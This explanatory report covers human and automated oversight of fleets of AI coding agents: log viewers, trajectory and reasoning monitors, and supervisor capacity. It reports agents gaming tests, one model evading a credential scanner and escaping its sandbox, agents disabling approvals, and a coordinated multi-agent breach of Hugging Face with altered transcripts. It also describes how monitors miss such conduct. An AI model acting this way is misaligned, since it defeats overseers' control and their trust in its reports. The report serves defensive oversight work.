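AgentGUI, a free interface from ETH Zürich, shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. For each agent, it also shows a feed of actions, a timeline, the files the agent has produced and its terminal output. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the interface helps people understand what an agent has done.

Eight participants examined records of completed runs in which the agent had either trained a model to classify medical images or improved the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. Each participant viewed one run in AgentGUI and another in Hermes Dashboard, the agent's standard viewer. Both viewers showed the same kinds of information. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time, which files it had made and what had gone wrong.

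Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the standard viewer, or 38% less time. To test whether this difference could be chance, Zhao and colleagues recalculated it for all 256 combinations of swapping or keeping each participant's interface labels. About six combinations gave a difference at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.023. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard viewer (p = 0.031), although one score of 50% with the standard viewer contributed to this gap. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

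This is decent evidence that organising a log well saves time, though the sample was small and AgentGUI's developers ran the study. It is weaker evidence about whether people would notice a problem they hadn't been asked about, because the researchers supplied the questions and told participants where to look. In one run, the agent copied the answers to practice questions into its final instructions, although its task forbade this. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. A supervisor should notice that, but the study measured only participants' answers to set questions. The runs also lasted 40 minutes or less, compared with the retailer's ten hours.

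A second experiment shows why a label like "Completed" needs checking. Zhao and colleagues asked small models to produce 15 files from a set of invented patient records. When a model stopped before finishing, another model compared its files with the task and sent back instructions for what to fix. One check raised a mid-sized model's completion rate from 44% to 78%, and the largest model's from 92% to 98%. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so some may still have been wrong.

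### Whether better displays help people catch errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this more directly in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online cart, listing a website's tuna appetisers, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the appetiser task in five of ten and the aquarium task in ten of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

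The second study compared three ways to summarise a completed run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. They took almost nine minutes per task with the checklist, compared with six and a half with the others. Each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

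Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it shows a sensible sequence of steps, while the error is usually inside one of them. Similarly, "run the tests, find the missing column, add it" is a sensible plan for the billing agent on either database.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of Magentic-UI's usual one. Half the answers were wrong. The published averages imply these counts:

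| Measure | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help participants catch any more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because they rejected fewer correct answers. They caught errors about 15% faster, although with so few participants this could be chance. The most worrying result is that participants who were wrong were more confident with the new display, though this was barely statistically significant.

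The checklist may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick beside it. Participants could also use the browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. People with less time might depend on the display more, which could help or mislead them.

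The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different tasks. AgentGUI made it easier to look up a known kind of fact, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether an answer was right, which required them to work out for themselves what might be wrong. A well-organised log will therefore help an investigator who already knows about the 2:14 command. The person on call at 2:13 still has to work out what might be wrong, and a clearer screen may only make them more comfortable with a mistake.

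The assumptions list still seems worth copying, because participants liked it and, in the second study, two used it to find errors. "Assumes that this is the test database" would be much more informative to the person on call than "Adding a missing column". But an agent that has confused two databases may not realise it is making an assumption, so the retailer should not rely on it to write that line. The retailer's table tool must have the name of the database it connects to, and could send that name straight to the dashboard.

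## Automated monitoring of whole runs and whole fleets

A model can read 60,000 calls in a night, which the person on call cannot do. Auto mode's classifier decides on one proposed action at a time, whereas a monitor can read the full sequence of an agent's actions and results, called its trajectory, and judge where it is heading.

### When every step looks acceptable

Suppose three of the billing service's tests fail under the new framework. At 1:10 the agent marks one as skipped because it covers a function the framework replaced. At 1:50 it loosens another, which compares prices, because the framework rounds differently. At 3:20 it deletes the third as a duplicate, then submits its work and reports that all tests pass.

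A good migration could include any one of these edits, and auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder. But together they may have removed the tests that would have shown customers being overcharged. A written rule can't easily prevent this, because the agent has to edit some tests. The warning sign is that each time a test failed, the agent changed the test instead of the code.

An agent can also deliberately split a forbidden action into steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a credential. The model then got the credential past the scanner in steps that each looked acceptable. It wrote, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

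### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built this model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked access to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one found a weakness in the sandbox after an hour and published the results.

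OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of their sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

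OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. It did not publish the number of cases, a detection rate or a false-positive rate. The runs cannot be repeated exactly, because the model's choices vary and OpenAI could not fully rebuild every environment. A replay with no bad action may therefore only mean that the model acted differently that time. OpenAI also knew about these failures when it built the monitor, so the test provides little evidence of how well the monitor would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

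The severity ratings are also open to question. OpenAI gives three examples of what the safeguards missed:

- The model started another coding agent with its approval checks switched off, although the task didn't require this.
- It logged into other machines belonging to its user without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to log into colleagues' machines.
- It issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it ran.

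The last of these was harmless only by luck. If the retailer's billing agent tried to log into another team's machines, the engineer would probably want to know.

OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects on his blog thezvi that the monitor catches attempts but doesn't address why the model makes them. He adds that OpenAI doesn't explain why its earlier system caught the incident only afterwards. Both objections seem fair. The monitor still reduces the damage a badly behaved model can do, but OpenAI has to keep improving it as models get better at finding gaps.

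### What a monitor reads and how often

A monitor that rereads the whole history at every check can become expensive. By the earlier estimate for logs, an agent's history reaches 4.8 MB by morning. The amount a monitor reads then depends on how often it runs:

| When the monitor runs | Calls between checks | Text it reads per agent |
|---|---|---|
| After every call | 1 | 2.9 GB |
| Every 5 minutes | 10 | 290 MB |
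| Every 30 minutes | 60 | 50 MB |
| Once, at the end | 1,200 | 4.8 MB |

A monitor that runs after every call reads about as much as the agent's own model, so it could double the night's cost. Running it every five minutes cuts the reading by 90%. The retailer could use that interval for most work and run an extra check whenever an agent changes a database or contacts an outside service. Even a single reading at the end may exceed what the monitor's model can take in at once, because 4.8 MB is roughly 1.2 million text tokens.

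A monitor also needs the right information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent logs through a monitor with rules about the order of events. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs lacked timestamps and usually lacked approvals. At that rate, it would flag about 15 of the retailer's 50 agents on a night when nothing went wrong.

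Omissions are especially hard to catch because they leave no event in the log. On a coding safety benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia also cite, agents skipped required actions more often than they took forbidden ones, and off-the-shelf models found at most 49% of the violations in coding and command-line runs. If the billing agent should back up a table before changing it, the monitor needs a list of required actions that includes the backup.

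### What a monitor may do alone

A monitor that runs every half hour would find the first two weakened tests at 2:00, well before anyone released the code. It would find the 2:14 change to the live database at 2:30, after the damage was done. Periodic monitoring therefore suits harm that builds up slowly, not a single irreversible action.

The monitor's authority also affects how much harm it can prevent. After the Hugging Face incident described below, OpenAI set rules for alerts from its own monitors. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. In those 30 minutes, one of the retailer's agents would make 60 calls and the whole fleet would make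 3,000.

OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. False alarms could stop useful work. OpenAI made the first version of its July monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

For the retailer, pausing an agent first and asking afterwards is probably the better default. A mistaken pause wastes some of one agent's working time, and the person on call can undo it with a message. Deleting a session or revoking a shared credential is harder to reverse, so a monitor should do either without asking only in a few cases agreed in advance, such as when an agent writes to the live database.

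### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this "chain of thought" can reveal a motive that the action does not. The edit that loosens the price test looks the same whether the agent wrote "the new framework rounds to four places" or "I can't fix this, so I'll widen the tolerance". Auto mode withholds the agent's prose from its classifier in case the prose persuades the classifier. A monitor that reads the reasoning can avoid most of that risk by treating it as possible evidence of a problem and never as an excuse.

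In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is the extent to which a model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested the model both in ordinary conditions and in conditions that encouraged it to evade the monitor.

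OpenAI concludes in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, but says this finding comes largely from tests in which the model was told to do so. In its system card, OpenAI also reports that it saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, unrelated text. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

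Better behaviour may not make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 sessions and the monitor catches 90% of those, so it misses one. If a newer model misbehaves in only five of 1,000 sessions but the monitor catches 60% of those, it misses two. OpenAI's published statements don't show whether more or less misbehaviour goes undetected with Astra than with older models.

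Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that repeats parts of its internal computation and so may need to write less of it down. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

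OpenAI has come to depend more on written reasoning. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever an Astra-class model uses tools, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These monitors also need to examine the agent's actions so they can still catch problems when the reasoning reveals little.

### Choices the user never saw

A monitor can also look for decisions that break no rule but that the user would want to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether models can find such decisions and point to the evidence. It has three sets of 100 examples:

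- In SpecGAP, the researchers removed several requirements from a project's description. The monitor has to find where the code makes a choice that the description no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to a project's code that contradict its description but still pass its existing tests. One example replaces exact matching with a looser comparison, which changes what a score means.
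- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives only the record from before the objection. In one case, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also tested organising the record before the monitor reads it. Ordinary code splits the record into pieces of evidence, each with its source, and groups the pieces into behaviours. In a session record, a behaviour is a request, the agent's action and its response. The code then groups related behaviours and links the groups. The table shows results for five of the eight models tested, first with the original record and then with the organised one.

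| Monitor | Found relevant evidence, FeedbackTrace | Identified the user's concern, FeedbackTrace (0 to 1) | Understood the change, SilentSwap (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% → 61% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% → 60% | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.22 → 0.27 |
| Kimi K3 | 55% → 61% | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% → 37% | 0.26 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.16 |

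Even the best monitors cited none of the relevant evidence in 39% of the real sessions. These scores measure how well a monitor finds a known problem, so a monitor could score well and still be hard to use if it also interrupted users over routine choices.

Longer records made the task harder. On average, three of the models gave relevant evidence in 66.7% of FeedbackTrace cases for the shortest third of inputs, but only 42.2% for the longest third. Organising the record raised the figure for the longest inputs by 10.8 points. The average FeedbackTrace input was about 54,000 text tokens, and the billing agent's full history would be more than 20 times as long, so a monitor for an overnight run would probably do worse unless it worked on shorter sections.

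Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one task, the agent's checks of an outside service passed only because they reused a stored response, so nobody had tested the live connection. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five cases with the method and in none without it. Five chosen cases can't establish a success rate, but they show the kind of report that would help the retailer's reviewer at 7 a.m.

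### State carried between steps

Some faults occur between tool calls, as when a summary of the history omits the engineer's instruction to leave the payments table alone. If the agent then changes the table, a monitor that reads only the tool calls cannot detect that the change violated an instruction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Extracting the constraints and storing them outside the summary preserved most of them.

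They propose recording what crosses each boundary where the harness moves information. There are eight:

| Transfer | Possible fault | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A tool result enters the model's input | It contains planted instructions | Its source and trust label |
| The harness assembles the input | It includes a security rule that nothing enforces | The rules and memories loaded, and the control for each rule |
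| The harness summarises the history | A user's constraint disappears | Constraints kept and dropped |
| The agent saves a memory | The content is false or planted | Its source and who wrote it |
| The harness merges memories | A claim loses the limits on its use | The original entries and their authority |
| The agent acts | The action has an unauthorised effect | The approval, how often the agent has used it, and the time |
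| The harness restores an earlier state | Discarded work still affects the model | Matching versions of the files, history and model server's cache |
| The agent starts a sub-agent | The sub-agent gets too much access | The task, data labels and permissions passed on |

Restoring an earlier state can fail if the model server's cache keeps traces of the cancelled attempt. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such traces changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Reading the request would not have revealed the cause, because the cancelled text was no longer in it.

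Each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone deletes or changes a record, the fingerprints no longer match. Shah and Kathrotia tested the records on 240 runs, inserting a fault into half of them.

| What the monitor could use | Faulty runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| A standard trace of the agent's events | 23.3% | 35.0% |
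| Transfer records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% |

The 98.3% result does not indicate performance on a real fleet, because Shah and Kathrotia inserted the same kinds of fault that their records are designed to expose. The result for tool calls is more informative, since it shows how many of these faults leave no trace in an ordinary action log. The records average 524 bytes, so storing two for each of the fleet's 60,000 calls would take only about 63 MB. Checks that need a model would cost more than storing these records.

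### The Hugging Face incident

A monitor that reads one session at a time can miss a danger spread across many sessions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws. The tests ran with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied software packages, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

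The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

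Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. One agent hesitated, then went ahead after another posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

### Signals that appear across sessions

No single session contained the whole attack. One agent found Hugging Face credentials and posted them, others used them to gain access, and others coordinated the work. A monitor reading one trajectory might have found a suspicious request, but it would have needed the other sessions to show the scale of the operation. Several signals come from comparing them:

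- **Shared places.** Agents with unrelated tasks write to and read from the same unusual location.
- **Travelling credentials.** A key that one agent finds soon appears in other agents' requests.
- **Sudden convergence.** Many agents drop different lines of work for the same one, as hundreds did on July 11 after one of them posted a working attack.
- **Combined load.** Each agent makes a tolerable number of requests, but together they overwhelm a service. This happened to OpenAI's package service on July 4.
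- **Chains of influence.** In a sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine whose assignments traced back to one coordinating agent.

The retailer could check for several of these without a model. Its harness and proxy could record which agents use each host, shared file and credential, then flag unusual overlaps. If each agent has a 1% chance of contacting a certain rare host in any half hour, and the agents act independently, the chance that at least five of the 50 do so in the same half hour is about 1 in 7,000. But an overlap may have an innocent explanation, such as a missing package that all the migrations need. It is a good reason to look at those sessions together, but only some overlaps justify an automatic pause.

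Understanding what a large group of agents did is much harder than noticing an overlap. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and their model usage over six days came to roughly $400,000. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, but it was often unreliable. It missed a lot of data in one early analysis and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. A company that uses the same model for both agent and monitor should expect the two to share some blind spots.

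The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of them, agents had altered the record of some tool calls. The alterations they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive, though it may be referring to different records. Altered records are another reason to compare transcripts with logs from the network and from outside services.

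### Why detection was late

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents to the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
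| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert led responders to a takeover of the package service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
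| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and linked it to the attack the next day |

One cause was that OpenAI did not run reasoning monitors on these evaluations, though it ran them on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim rests on OpenAI's own tests after the breach, and the company had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors for such reviews. Wijk and colleagues could not check the claim because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

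The problem with the June 27 alert was different. The tool worked and the responders found the message board, but the run continued anyway. A more sensitive monitor would not have helped unless someone had treated its alert as a reason to stop the run. The July 5 response fixed the service but did not address the agents' tendency to use it as a message board, and by July 8 the agents had a new one.

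OpenAI has since set clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop or restart a run. It is also building a tool that halts evaluations by task or type of agent, so that responders don't have to find each one. The retailer could prepare on a smaller scale at 9 p.m. by writing down which alerts stop the whole fleet and what someone must find out before restarting it. The person on call should not have to work out whether they are allowed to stop the other 48 agents if two with unrelated tasks start exchanging credentials at 2:14.

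## How many agents one person can supervise

Classifiers and monitors reduce how often a person has to check an agent, but they still refer some decisions to a person. During the night at the retailer, one engineer handles those decisions. If too many agents need the engineer at once, the agents sit idle or continue without a proper check.

### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study the remote control of robots met this problem in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable (T) and how long each intervention takes (S):

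fan-out = T/S + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of an engineer's attention. While it works, the engineer has time for ten others, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 20/2 + 1 = 11.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea by having people steer up to 18 simulated robots through mazes. In mazes with many obstacles, people kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when using the simplest type, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. With fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. The number of coding agents one person can supervise will likewise depend on the model and the task.

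Olsen and Wood first measured T by leaving a robot alone until it stopped. This overestimated how long people would leave it alone. In practice, people stepped in when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter goals because they didn't trust it. A company could make a similar mistake by using the time between an agent's questions as T, since the billing agent might work for an hour without asking anything and be wrong the whole time.

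A longer T isn't always an improvement, either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lets a person ignore it for longer, but the robot doesn't get any more done. A more independent robot may also need such elaborate instructions that it takes more attention overall.

### When requests queue

The estimate of 11 assumes perfect timing, with each agent needing help just as the engineer finishes with the previous one. In practice, three agents may need help at once and then none for ten minutes. The engineer can't use those idle minutes to handle requests that haven't arrived yet, so a queue can form even when the engineer has enough time on average.

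A simple model shows how long the queue gets. One supervisor answers requests in the order they arrive. Each agent works alone for a random time that averages 20 minutes, then stops and waits. Each answer takes a random time that averages 2 minutes. Both times follow an exponential distribution, so an agent that has worked for 19 minutes is no more likely to ask for help in the next minute than one that has just started. The calculation goes like this:

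1. Suppose n of the N agents are waiting or getting help. The other N − n are working, so new requests arrive at a rate of (N − n)/20 a minute. The supervisor completes them at a rate of 1/2 a minute.
2. In the long run, the number of agents needing help rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back. If p(n) is the share of time that n agents need help, then p(n) × (N − n)/20 = p(n + 1) × 1/2, which gives p(n + 1) = p(n) × (N − n)/10.
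3. With 11 agents, p(1) = 1.1 p(0), p(2) = 1.1 p(0), p(3) = 0.99 p(0), and so on up to p(11). The 12 shares come to 6.13 p(0) and must add up to 1, so p(0) = 0.163. The supervisor is idle 16% of the time and busy 84%.
4. A supervisor who is busy for a share U of the time completes U/2 requests a minute. Each agent makes one request per cycle of 20 + W + 2 minutes, where W is the average wait, so the fleet makes N/(22 + W) requests a minute. These two rates must be equal, so W = 2N/U − 22. For 11 agents, W is about 4.3 minutes.

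The same steps give these results for other fleets:

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any moment, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.9 minutes | 4.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 minutes | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes | 8.4 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 18 minutes | 10.0 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 78 minutes | 10.0 |

Fifty agents get no more done than 20, because in both cases the supervisor can restart only about 30 agents an hour. In the fleet of 50, each agent works for 20 minutes out of every 100, so it does about two hours of work in a ten-hour night.

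A supervisor also shouldn't be busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators' performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this model, that limit allows eight agents. With 50 agents, staying within the limit would require each one to work alone for an average of about 137 minutes between requests.

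### What the calculation leaves out

Switching between agents takes time. Olsen and Wood divide an intervention into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. They expect the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows. If those two parts added one minute to each intervention, the basic fan-out estimate would fall from 11 to between seven and eight.

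The model also treats every request as equally urgent. A question about a file name can wait 78 minutes with little harm. But if a monitor reports that an agent is damaging live data, the agent could make another 156 calls in that time unless something pauses it.

The fan-out formula's largest omission is errors for which no agent asks for help. For example, OpenAI's automatic reviewer would replace the fleet's 4,320 approval requests a night with about 18 stops. At 2 minutes each, the stops would take 36 minutes of a person's time, while the requests would take 144 hours. Each agent would run for about 28 hours between stops, and the formula would let one person supervise 834 agents. That number is absurd as a guide to safety, because the formula doesn't account for what the agents do between stops.

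Cummings and Mitchell measured the effect of unnoticed problems. Twelve people, most of them military personnel or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator dealt with a problem, 35 seconds while they queued behind another drone, and 264 seconds while the operator had not noticed that anything was wrong.

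Adding the waits to the fan-out formula lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by between 36% and 67%. The same reduction would lower an estimate of 11 to about four to seven. The reduction was still 36% with the most automated display, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Another display highlighted future busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. Some operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed problems that had already begun. Only three people used each display, so this is weak evidence, but it is still a reason to be careful with dashboards that give the person on call more things to optimise.

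Developers who run several agents at once seem to settle on small numbers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a research organisation who regularly did this. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran two to four. One used a cloud service to hand out small, separate problems to 20 sessions. Even with these numbers, developers sometimes missed an agent that had stalled or asked a question, and forgot which session was doing what.

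Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps developers plan parallel work and see which agent needs them. In a test with 16 developers on short tasks, participants using the tool completed 63% more tasks per unit of time and supervised about one more agent at peak. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. A company that counts only completed tasks could therefore overestimate how many agents its supervisors can properly check.

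### Vigilance and over-reliance

A person who rarely finds a problem tends to look less carefully. Bainbridge's paper on the "ironies of automation" described a related problem, that a person who supervises an automatic process loses the practice needed to take over when it fails. Later research found that reliable automation leads people to monitor it less. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and tests whether something similar happens with coding agents.

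In their experiment, 36 participants each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions. It contained a fault that made the supplied checks fail for another two, and a fault that the checks did not catch for the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

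A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after one with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

Careful checking also took time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. If the retailer's reviewer spent 10.8 minutes on each of 50 finished migrations, the morning review would take nine hours, however fast the agents worked. Each migration would probably take longer than that to review, because it is much larger than one function.

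A warning doesn't always help. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by an agent in their code. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

The findings about drones and other machines apply only partly to software agents, because a late response to a software agent does less harm. A drone that nobody attends to may fly into danger, whereas a coding agent that stops to ask a question usually only delays its own work. Its supervisor can also read the log, rerun the tests and often restore an earlier version.

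Faults are harder to notice in software than in drone flights. An operator can see on a map that a drone has entered a threat area, but the code from a bad migration may look as tidy as the code from a good one. Unlike drones, agents also describe their own work in confident prose. The tendency to trust a system that usually works therefore probably applies to software agents too, but the exact number of machines per person does not, and none of these experiments put one person in charge of 50 agents overnight.

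### How developers check their agents

Experiments show what people miss when researchers plant faults, but not how they supervise agents in their own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about this in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly and most used them daily. They described four kinds of oversight:

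- **Setting limits beforehand.** Some developers spent a long time writing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, while others relied on the default settings.
- **Planning with the agent.** They asked for a plan, questioned it, and split the task into pieces small enough to test separately. Some wrote the most important lines of code themselves.
- **Watching it work.** They rarely did this. They noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.
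- **Reviewing the result.** They discussed this most. They compared the old code with the new, ran tests or asked another model for its opinion.

Developers reviewed an agent's code more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstration. Review was slow partly because people found it harder to understand code they hadn't written. After asking an agent to fix one fault, they also had to recheck everything in case it had changed something else.

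To save time, they used four rules of thumb. Each could fail during the retailer's night:

| Rule of thumb | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | "Add the missing column" is a sensible plan, but the agent carries it out on the live database |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | The agent has loosened or deleted the tests that would have failed |
| A quick look will reveal any serious problem | One wrong database name is easy to miss in a long list of changes |
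| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | The engineer doesn't know the new framework well, so nobody checks how the agent uses it |

One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. That check is useful only if the two agents' mistakes are independent.

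Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these rules as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That is fair for small tasks, where a quick look covers much of the work, but less reassuring for long runs, where the same rules leave much more unchecked.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Most participants had plenty of money and computing power for AI tools. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, which probably explains why they saw little need to watch the agents work. The interviews are therefore a better guide to how a skilled person uses one agent during the day than to how anyone supervises a fleet. They also took place more than a year ago, when agents needed help more often.

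### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval for each action about 20% of the time, while users with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time.

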